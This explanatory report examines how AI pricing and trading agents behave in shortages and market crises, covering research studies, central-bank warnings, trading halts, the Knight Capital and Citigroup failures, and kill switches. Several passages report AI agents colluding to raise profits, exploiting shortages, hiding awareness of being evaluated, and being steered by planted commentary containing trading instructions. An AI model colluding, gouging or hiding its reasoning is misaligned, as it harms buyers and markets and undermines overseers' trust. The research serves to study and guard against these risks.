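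The instructions probably account for part of this. They tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena, they add that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", according to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising the tests of Mythos Preview. Pressure alone can change a model's prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers asked for significantly more when an authority figure told them the task was urgent, even with an overseer watching. A shop owner losing money in an emergency might give such instructions, though it would be unwise.

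The models may also have treated the vending business as a game. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, reports significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated, which the model does not always express. Selling crisps at a markup to another program in a game is weak evidence about how the same model would price masks for frightened people. But it does show that the model can spot a shortage and profit from it without anyone suggesting it.

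*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) gives a clearer measurement, though it simulates captive buyers rather than an emergency. Households sell spare electricity to neighbours, whose only alternative is to pay the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The language-model sellers could see past prices and kept raising their own as buyers continued to accept them. The price reached 18 cents, compared with an equilibrium of 15 cents and about 16.5 cents for simpler learning programs. The utility's price limited what sellers could charge, but many buyers in the 2020 mask shortage had no such alternative.

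Most other studies of pricing by language models cannot show what happens in a shortage, because their sellers cannot run out of stock. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a typical example, each seller can serve any number of customers at a constant cost of 1 per item, and customers choose by price according to a fixed formula. If the number of customers doubled, every seller would sell twice as much and the most profitable price would stay the same. The formula can still show what happens when a rival sells out. With two sellers, the most profitable price for each is about 1.47. If one runs out of stock, the other's rises to about 1.80, an increase of 22%. An agent that charged more than that would earn less for its owner.

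*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) included a sudden shift in buyers' preferences halfway through. The model sellers often failed to revise their bids enough afterwards. Such sellers might keep prices low when demand surges, which helps buyers at first, but they might also keep prices high after supplies return.

Sellers that use language models could also affect the prices that older software sets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), models that competed with simple undercutting rules soon learned to set a high price for the rules to follow. In the mask example, Erin's program followed Henry's high price by accident, but a language model in Henry's place might choose its price with that reaction in mind. The study did not test a shortage, and its results varied widely with how the researchers set up the agents.

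A shop can handle a shortage badly without raising prices if it puts stock in the wrong place. *AutoVend* (2026) gives a single model 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, all supplied from one warehouse. Four of the five models it tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. Older software may still be better at getting goods to where people want them during a shortage.

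Models can also err in the buyers' favour. Anthropic put an earlier version of Claude in charge of a real shop in its San Francisco office, where staff talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In a shortage, a seller that gives in so easily would sell its stock to the most persistent customers, who may not be the ones who need it most.

A model's judgment of whether a price is fair depends heavily on its instructions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) asked GPT-4 the question about raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, and told it to answer with various political views. With left-wing views, it always judged the original increase unfair or very unfair. With conservative or libertarian views, it was more accepting. GPT-4 was only judging a shop's price, so its answers don't show what it would charge if it ran the shop.

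## Would many AI agents react alike, and would that deepen a crisis?

In Wang and Saxena's simulations, crashes happened only when hundreds of agents sold within minutes of each other. Real agents can act alike for several reasons, some of which apply even though the agents have different owners who choose different software.

### Four causes of correlated behaviour

Behaviour is correlated when many agents take the same action at the same time, whatever the cause. The most obvious cause is a shared model, because agents running the same model tend to answer the same question in the same way. Agents on different models may still act alike because they read the same data. In October 2016, some banks' programs stopped quoting sterling after losing the same futures price.

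Similar objectives can also make agents act together, as they did with the portfolio insurers of 1987. Loss limits have the same effect.

In economics, an agent herds only if it ignores its own information and copies the others, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of herding.

| Cause | Effect of a wider mix of models |
|---|---|
| Same model | Reduces it, as far as the models really differ |
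| Same data | Little, unless some models doubt what others believe. Separate sources help more |
| Similar objectives | Almost none, since a 3% loss limit takes effect at 3% on any model. Varied limits help more |
| Herding | Some, because an agent that sticks to its own information gives the others something new to observe |

### The central bankers' warning

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gives the fullest version of the warning in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). Hall imagines a neural network called Val that trades on what assets are worth. If Val outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and to programs like it, and other strategies lose their funding. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but the market becomes "increasingly brittle and highly correlated". As more money pursues the same opportunities,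 each trade earns less, so firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns.

This has happened without AI. In the mid-1990s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was making large profits with mathematical models, and other firms were hiring mathematicians to do the same. The fund's risk calculations used data that didn't go back as far as the 1987 crash. It nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

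Hall calls the prediction about AI an intuition and says it is not guaranteed. New models might make traders more varied at first, and more alike only after firms have agreed on the best design. People differ partly because nobody can read everything, and that source of variety would shrink if every program could read everything. Hall also worries that similar stop-losses, which already make high-frequency firms sell together, could spread to algorithms with much larger positions.

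Another of Hall's imaginary programs, Flo, trades on what other traders are about to do. Flo might learn to make shocks worse because it earns most when markets are unstable. This behaviour could stay hidden until a shock came. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned again in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

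Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in her speech *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann are more concerned about speed. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports their argument that AI will probably make crises more intense because it can respond to shocks so quickly. The portfolio insurers of 1987 went into the weekend with most of their selling still to do, whereas AI agents would have finished on the Friday. The outcome might have been no better, and exchanges and regulators would not have had the weekend to prepare. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, crashes were deeper when agents made decisions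 more frequently. Speed can also help, because if agents all quickly assess a shock as minor, they will soon buy again.

In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee extended this argument to banking. According to Business Quarter, the committee said that agents managing people's savings could speed up the movement of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. It added that this could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

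All these warnings are about the future. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* took a similar view in April 2026. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

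### Do more capable models act more alike?

The best evidence for the warning comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which divides each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, and pushes the price towards that value. The rest may respond to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. This second part may be reasonable, but it doesn't help bring the price closer to the true value.

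If these remainders are unrelated, they cancel out when many agents trade. Let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's remainder (a measure of how widely it varies) and *ρ* the average correlation between two agents' remainders. With *N* agents, the variance of the average remainder is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second doesn't depend on *N*, so it sets a floor.

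Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading situations that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model in each situation, removed the part explained by a straight-line response to the gap, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives the following variances.

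| Number of agents | Correlated as measured | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 |

Adding agents beyond the first ten makes almost no difference. The typical size of the average remainder is the square root of its variance, so a thousand correlated agents push the price off course about 22 times as hard as a thousand uncorrelated ones.

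The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability by a general exam and by a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, neither of which tests trading. Capability and having the same provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when they used the exam scores, and 48% when they used the ranking. Capability was statistically significant both times, but having the same provider was not. The paper concludes that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause.

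That conclusion goes further than the data support. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the experiment used seven, so presumably only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The finding about capability is firmer, but each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent and the reported significance is probably too high. Weaker models may also answer more randomly, which would lower the correlation even if their underlying tendencies were the same. That randomness would still matter in a market, because random errors cancel out in a way that shared errors don't.

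The straight-line fit may also exaggerate the correlation. If every capable model buys more as the gap widens but stops at a sensible maximum, a straight line can't capture the levelling off. It leaves the same remainder for all of them, which raises the measured correlation even though they are only responding to the gap in the same prudent way.

### Accurate and false information

Acting alike is not harmful in itself. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, with language-model agents trading alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The agents saw the price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value.

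The researchers ran this market separately with each of three models. When all the traders were agents, the price was on average about $1.33 from the true value with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, but it traded most cautiously for a given gap between the price and the true value, so it corrected errors more slowly.

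In another version, every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. If the asset is worth $120 and its price is $100, an agent that accepts the commentary values it at only $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy. When all the traders were agents given this commentary, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. All of the three models' orders did so when the commentary was a mixture of ordinary good and bad news.

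This was a severe test because the commentary was unanimous, lasted for the whole simulation and included an instruction, and the agents had no way to check it. A person given the same eight messages for 100 rounds might also have believed them. But the random traders did better simply because they ignored the news and their errors cancelled out.

Ross and colleagues also work out what mixing models can achieve. Let *a* be the share of the remainder's variance that comes from an agent's type of model, and *p* the share that comes from circumstances common to all agents. Two agents of the same type then have a correlation of *a* + *p*, and two of different types have a correlation of *p*. If a large market has *m* equally common types, a random pair is of the same type with probability 1/*m*, so the average correlation is

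*ρ* = *p* + *a*/*m*.

If *a* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.2, one type of model gives a correlation of 0.5, two types 0.35, four types 0.275 and ten types 0.23. The first few additions bring most of the benefit, and no number of types brings the correlation below 0.2, the value of *p*. A false report that reaches everyone raises *p*, so mixing models does little against it. In Wang and Saxena's market, a mixture of three models barely softened the crash that followed a headline.

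The formula is optimistic because it assumes that different types of model have unrelated tendencies. The experiment with 64 situations suggests that capable models from different companies share some tendencies, which would also count towards *p*.

In the simulated markets, the main thing the agents had in common was that they all started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Real investors' cash and holdings differ much more, so the correlation between their agents should be lower.

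Even where a mix of models would help, no single firm has much reason to contribute to it. A fund that chooses a less capable model to add variety bears all the losses from its worse trades, while everyone shares the benefit of a steadier market.

### Language models herd less than professionals

The main evidence against the warning comes from Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve. They repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's herding experiment, replacing the 32 finance professionals with language models.

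A simple example shows when herding makes sense. An asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chances. Traders act one at a time, and each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the first two traders get hints that the asset is worth $100, and buy. Mia, who is third, gets a hint that it is worth nothing. Together, the three hints imply a 70% chance that the asset is worth $100, so if the price is still $50, she should buy despite her own hint. Everyone after her should do the same, and from then on the trades reveal nothing new. Economists call this an information cascade.

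In a market that works well, the first two purchases would have raised the price to about $84, which is what the asset is worth given two good hints. Mia values it at $70, so she should sell, and her sale reveals her bad hint to the others. A price that responds to trades gives people a reason to use their own information, and an investor who follows the crowd anyway is often making a mistake. Herding can still be the best choice in more complicated cases, for example when a trader is unsure how much the others know.

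Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the four models' results. They call a decision rational if it follows the trader's private information.

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

The ranges cover different settings of the experiment. When the models disregarded their own hints, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by investors copying each other.

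The models relied too much on their own hints and sometimes lost money by ignoring the information in others' trades. After the researchers added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models sometimes joined cascades when that was profitable, but they still tended not to follow the crowd. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so agents in real use may herd somewhat more than the main results suggest. The models are also old by late 2026, and the original study, published in 2009, may have been in their training data.

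One variation of the experiment, however, suggests that different models can make the same mistake. The original experiment used neutral colours for the hints. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models behaved much as before. When they swapped the colours, very few decisions were rational. That result is an average across four models from three companies, so it could be very low only if all four went wrong in the same way. The models weren't copying one another, but they had presumably all learned from human writing that red means danger.

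### Moving together without herding

The two main studies appear to disagree because they tested different things. The Federal Reserve experiment gave each agent its own hint and tested whether the agent would use it. In the misinformation experiment, all the agents read the same commentary. An agent that relies firmly on its own information will resist a crowd, but it will act like the crowd if everyone has the same information.

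Suppose 1,000 agents each buy one share after a good hint and sell one after a bad hint, without looking at what the others do. Each hint is right 70% of the time. If the asset is worth buying and each agent gets its own independent hint, about 700 buy and 300 sell, and these numbers hardly vary from one occasion to the next. If they all get the same hint, all 1,000 buy 70% of the time and all 1,000 wrongly sell the other 30%.

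Average purchases and each agent's accuracy are the same in both cases, so a firm that tests one agent at a time can't detect the difference. The difference is also hard to see in trading records, where traders can move together because their information happens to coincide, which economists call "spurious herding".

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, but news brings them closer to the second. On a quiet day, one agent may be reading a company's accounts while another follows the oil price. When an alarming headline appears, all the agents are likely to read it. If more capable models also interpret it the same way, a market of agents could have fewer slow bubbles and more sudden jumps than a human one.

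Research on bubbles fits this pattern. Henning and colleagues had language models trade an asset in a laboratory market, and Hansen and Lee report that prices stayed near the asset's fundamental value. But the models had the expected dividends and the interest rate, which are enough to calculate that value. Ross and colleagues' agents also did well when they had a good estimate of the value, which investors usually lack in a real crisis.

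### Agents that learn by trial and error

Some trading agents use Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a running score for each action it can take, updates the score after seeing the result, and usually chooses the action with the highest score. It has no instructions to interpret and no human writing to draw on, so it can behave quite differently from a language model in the same crisis.

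Kartik Anand and co-authors compared the two kinds of agent as investors in a mutual fund. The setting resembles a bank run. Suppose Nick is one of 100 investors who each have $100 in a bond fund. The fund pays $100 to anyone who leaves, but it has to sell bonds at 10% below their value to raise the cash. Those who stay share what is left and then earn a 5% return. If ten people leave, those who stay end up with about $104 each, so Nick should stay. If 30 leave, he gets $100 either way. If 50 leave, those who stay get about $93 each, so he should leave too.

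Nick's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and a run can start without bad news about the bonds. Anand and co-authors found that Q-learning investors withdrew more than economic theory predicts and so made the fund more fragile, while language-model investors stayed closer to the theory.

A general weakness of learning by trial and error would produce this result. If a Q-learning investor stays in the fund during a few bad rounds, its score for staying falls below its score for leaving. It then rarely stays again, so it has little chance to learn that staying usually earns more. Leaving always earns $100, so the score for leaving doesn't fall in the same way. Investors who learn separately can all develop this bias without copying each other or sharing data.

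Agents that learn by trial and error can also come to collude, which is the danger Hall warned about most recently. Unlike herding agents, colluding agents in effect cooperate to raise their profits. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error. According to Hall's 2024 speech, these traders earned almost as much as a full cartel in some conditions, although nobody had designed them to collude.

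When prices contained little noise, the programs learned to trade gently as long as they could infer from the price that the others were doing the same, and aggressively otherwise. When prices were noisy, they all became too cautious. This is probably the same weakness as in the fund, since an aggressive trade that loses money through bad luck gets a low score and the program seldom tries it again. Both behaviors made prices less informative and reduced liquidity.

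Using Q-learning programs of this kind from different suppliers would add little variety, because the bias comes from the learning method they share. A market that combined them with language models and fixed-rule programs would probably be more varied, but it would still be vulnerable if all three types had the same loss limit.

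## Which trading halts, limits and kill switches have worked?

A loss limit inside one agent protects its owner, but it can't stop a fall that many agents cause together. Banks, brokers and exchanges therefore have their own safeguards. Exchanges impose trading halts, which pause trading when prices move too far. A kill switch immediately stops an agent and cancels its outstanding orders.

| Where the safeguard sits | What triggers it | What it stops |
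|---|---|---|
| In the agent | The agent's own losses or holdings reach a cap | That agent's new orders |
| At the firm or broker | An order looks too large or badly priced, total exposure passes a limit, or a person presses the kill switch | One firm's orders, on every exchange |
| At the exchange | The price moves too far or too fast | Everyone's trading in one share or the whole market |

A firm can find out why it placed an order, so it can tell a mistake from a deliberate sale, which an exchange usually can't do. But an exchange receives orders from many firms, so it can interrupt a fall in prices even when no single firm did anything wrong.

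### Halts in a single share or contract

The five-second pause in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010 is probably the most successful halt on record. The exchange's software pauses trading, while still accepting new orders, if executing all the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price more than a set amount. Prices began to recover after the pause, while the mutual fund company still had more than half of its contracts to sell, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller finishing. But this is only one case, and the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers.

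A pause on one exchange was enough for the E-mini because it trades on only one. American shares trade on many, and in 2010 some kept falling elsewhere after the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading. The limit up–limit down rule, which US regulators approved in 2012, applies to all the exchanges at once. It is the exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulations. The rule sets a band around a reference price, which is the five-minute average but changes only when the new average differs by at least 1%. The band extends 5% either way for shares of large companies and 10% for most others. A 15-second countdown to a halt starts when the best offer to sell reaches the bottom of the band or the best bid reaches the top.

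As in those simulations, the band stops sudden jumps but allows gradual falls. A $100 share losing $3 a minute would reach the bottom of a 5% band in about two minutes. If it lost $1 a minute, its five-minute average would be only about $2.50 above the current price. Even if the reference price lagged by another 1%, the band would move down fast enough for the share to reach $85 in 15 minutes without a halt.

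The rule made trading problems worse on the morning of 24 August 2015. After a plunge in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after the opening, and many New York shares opened late. This disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and selling it when it is more expensive. That morning they couldn't tell what many of the baskets were worth, so they bid very low or not at all. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded more than 20% below its previous close.

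More than 1,000 halts followed, mostly in such funds, and some of them blocked the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share but the fund has traded down to $70. With a 10% band, it can rise only to $77 before the next halt. If it reopens no higher than the top of the last band each time, further halts come at about $85 and $93, so it goes through three halts to get close to $95. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes. Other venues now wait for the share's main exchange to hold an auction, and the auction's permitted price range widens in steps until buyers and sellers match.

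### Halts across a whole market

China's rule for halting its whole stock market lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices fell far enough to trigger both halts on the first day. On 7 January they did so again within half an hour of the opening. When trading resumed after the first halt that day, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% in only a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

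The United States uses wider steps. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

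On three of the four days the market closed below the level at which trading had halted, so the halts did not end the selling. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never fell the 13% that would have triggered a second halt. A review by the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, the reviewers were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

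### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Suppose Olga plans to sell shares by this evening. The index is down 6.5%, and a 7% fall would stop trading. If she waits, she may not be able to sell, so she sells now. Her sale brings the halt closer and gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

How much Olga should hurry depends on how long she would be stuck. If prices move at random with a standard deviation of *σ* over a trading day, the standard deviation over a fraction *t* of the day is *σ*√*t*. In a panic, *σ* might be 5%.

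| Length of halt | Typical price move in that time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.07% |
| 5 minutes | 0.6% |
| 15 minutes | 1.0% |
| A whole session | 5.0% |

Few sellers would rush to avoid a risk of 0.07%, but many would rush to avoid 5%. The cases roughly fit this pattern. China's second threshold closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points below the first. On 27 October 1997, when American rules also allowed an early close, the Dow Jones index fell to the second threshold about 25 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. In March 2020 the next threshold was six points away and would have triggered only another 15-minute halt, and the exchanges' review found no clear magnet effect. But that was a weak test, because three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening.

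A study of Taiwanese shares, which had daily limits of 7% in each direction, found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Such effects are hard to isolate in any study because a market near a threshold is usually moving fast for other reasons. On 11 January 2016, with trading halts suspended, the Chinese index closed about 5% down. This suggests that the halt rule had contributed to the falls to 7% the week before, though one day isn't enough to prove it.

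### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

When a fault begins at one firm, that firm can stop it without halting other firms' trading. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares, had no working way to do this. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server received 212 small customer orders on 1 August. They started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges because the counter no longer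 stopped it when the customers' orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Knight's orders made up over half of all trading in 37 companies' shares, and the price of each moved by more than 10%.

None of Knight's limits could stop the router. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew evenly, they passed that limit in less than a second. At the same rate of loss, stopping there would have cost Knight about $140,000. A separate cap on order prices did not apply because the orders involved had arrived before the market opened. The main risk monitor sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

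Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and orders sent to those servers then triggered Power Peg too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had switched off the router before diagnosing it, Knight would have lost some business for a morning. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop.

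### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London business had many more controls than Knight, and those controls stopped most of a much larger mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked a field that should have shown this total. But a data feed was down and the program used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader.

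At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest with one click, without reading the whole list. A last box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
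|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each share separately. The limit was $2 billion an order, and the average order in the basket was $1.3 billion. A basket of 349 orders could have totalled nearly $700 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket, which would have cancelled all the orders. London had only a soft limit on the total, and its warning could not show the amount because of the missing data.

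The selling program itself did a lot to limit the damage by spreading the orders over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

One control suspended an order if the share's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, and nobody reviewed it in the two years before the error. At 15%, the control stopped only $2.4 billion of orders. Loosening it may have been sensible at the time, but the change needed an expiry date.

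The people monitoring the trades did worse than the software. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. When the market fell, the desk called colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the sale ended. The trader, rather than the monitoring teams, noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

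### What the rules require

Both firms broke rules that already existed. Since 2011 the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) said was its first case under the rule.

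The European Union's RTS 6, technical standards in force since 2018, requires a kill switch, which Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every venue it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. RTS 6 also requires testing, limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept these standards after leaving the EU. Citigroup could cancel its orders, but that was of little use until somebody realised that they were a mistake.

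These rules apply to orders from any kind of software, so a language-model agent that trades through a broker is subject to the broker's limits. However, the limits are meant to catch one customer's large mistake. If hundreds of agents each sell $30,000 of the same share after a headline, every order is small and correctly priced, so they all pass the brokers' checks.

### What the Bank of England has proposed for AI agents

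In 2026 the Bank of England began to discuss stops designed for AI agents, mostly in general terms. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of bankers, technology companies and academics, whose views are not Bank policy. Members thought agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and some worried that a kill switch could also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether older trading algorithms already posed the same danger. One group suggested defining circuit breakers in advance for particular high-risk uses.

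In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Sarah Breeden said in a June speech that the Bank and its partners were considering whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). She proposed no specific rules (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey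 calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

In its November assessment, the committee asked for safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents. According to Business Quarter, firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. An agents-only halt, like the freeze Wang and Saxena simulated, would depend on such records. The Bank is also studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements.

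*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to payment networks such as Visa or SWIFT could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". This would suit an agent that shops or pays bills. It could backfire with an agent that trades on borrowed money, because an agent that can't post more collateral may face forced liquidation.

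Some members of parliament proposed a broader power that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government had not endorsed the proposal when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* described it. Shutting down a data centre to stop one trading agent would also cut off its other users, possibly including the banks trying to contain the problem.

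### What a stop costs and how trading restarts

Knight was losing about $170,000 a second, too fast for a person to decide how to respond. Automatic stops sometimes trigger by mistake, but for a single firm that is usually worth accepting. If a stop on a router like Knight's triggered wrongly once a month, and each mistake cost $100,000 in lost business, the firm would lose $1.2 million a year. The stop would still be worthwhile if it prevented a $460 million loss more than once every 380 years or so.

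An exchange has to be more careful, because its halts also stop people who have done nothing wrong and may urgently need cash. If a broker has to sell some of a client's shares and trading in them stops, the broker carries the risk until trading resumes. It may demand more cash from the client, who may raise it by selling something that is still trading. A long halt in one market can therefore move the selling into another. This is a reason to halt closely linked markets together, as the American market-wide rule does with shares and share futures. Linked markets also need to reopen in a sensible order. A fund should not resume trading before most of the shares it holds, because otherwise nobody can tell what the fund is worth.

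A kill switch cancels orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had over $6 billion of unwanted positions to unwind in an open market. Selling them all at once would have moved prices again.

Making it too easy to restart trading can undo a successful stop. At Citigroup, the desk covering for the absent team could release the 242 suspended orders. If it had treated them as routine and done so, up to $163 billion of selling would have resumed. Calling the trader to ask what the orders were for would have exposed the mistake.

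## How can an agent's conduct in a crisis be specified in advance?

Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they made the failure worse while looking for its cause. Citigroup loosened a limit during one crisis and never tightened it afterwards. Both firms could have settled these matters in advance, and a crisis specification does so for an automated agent. It usually includes a fallback mode, a simpler and more cautious set of rules that the agent switches to when conditions are abnormal.

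| What the specification must settle | A shop's pricing agent | An agent that trades shares |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a crisis, and who declares it | An official proclamation for the county, or demand at three times its usual level | A trading halt, or a fall of 3% within five minutes |
| What changes | A lower price ceiling and a purchase limit | Smaller orders and no new borrowing |
| What the agent must keep doing | Selling the stock it has | Meeting demands for collateral |
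| When it must stop or ask a person | Its cost data are missing, or someone orders 50 masks | It has lost 3%, or two price feeds disagree |
| How it returns to normal | The proclamation has ended and customer numbers have been near normal for a week | A person approves, and agents restart at different times |

The answers in the table are only illustrations. Emergency pricing laws already set real answers for shops, and exchange rules set some for traders.

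### Who declares an emergency

In California, price limits take effect when the president, the governor or a local government proclaims an emergency, according to *Price Gouging*, a guide from the state's emergency services office. A program can follow this rule easily because a proclamation has a date and a place. But it has to track products separately, because the limits on food, medical supplies and fuel last 30 days and those on repair and clean-up work last 180, unless officials extend them. After storms in late December 2025, the limits on repair work in six counties ran until 22 June 2026.

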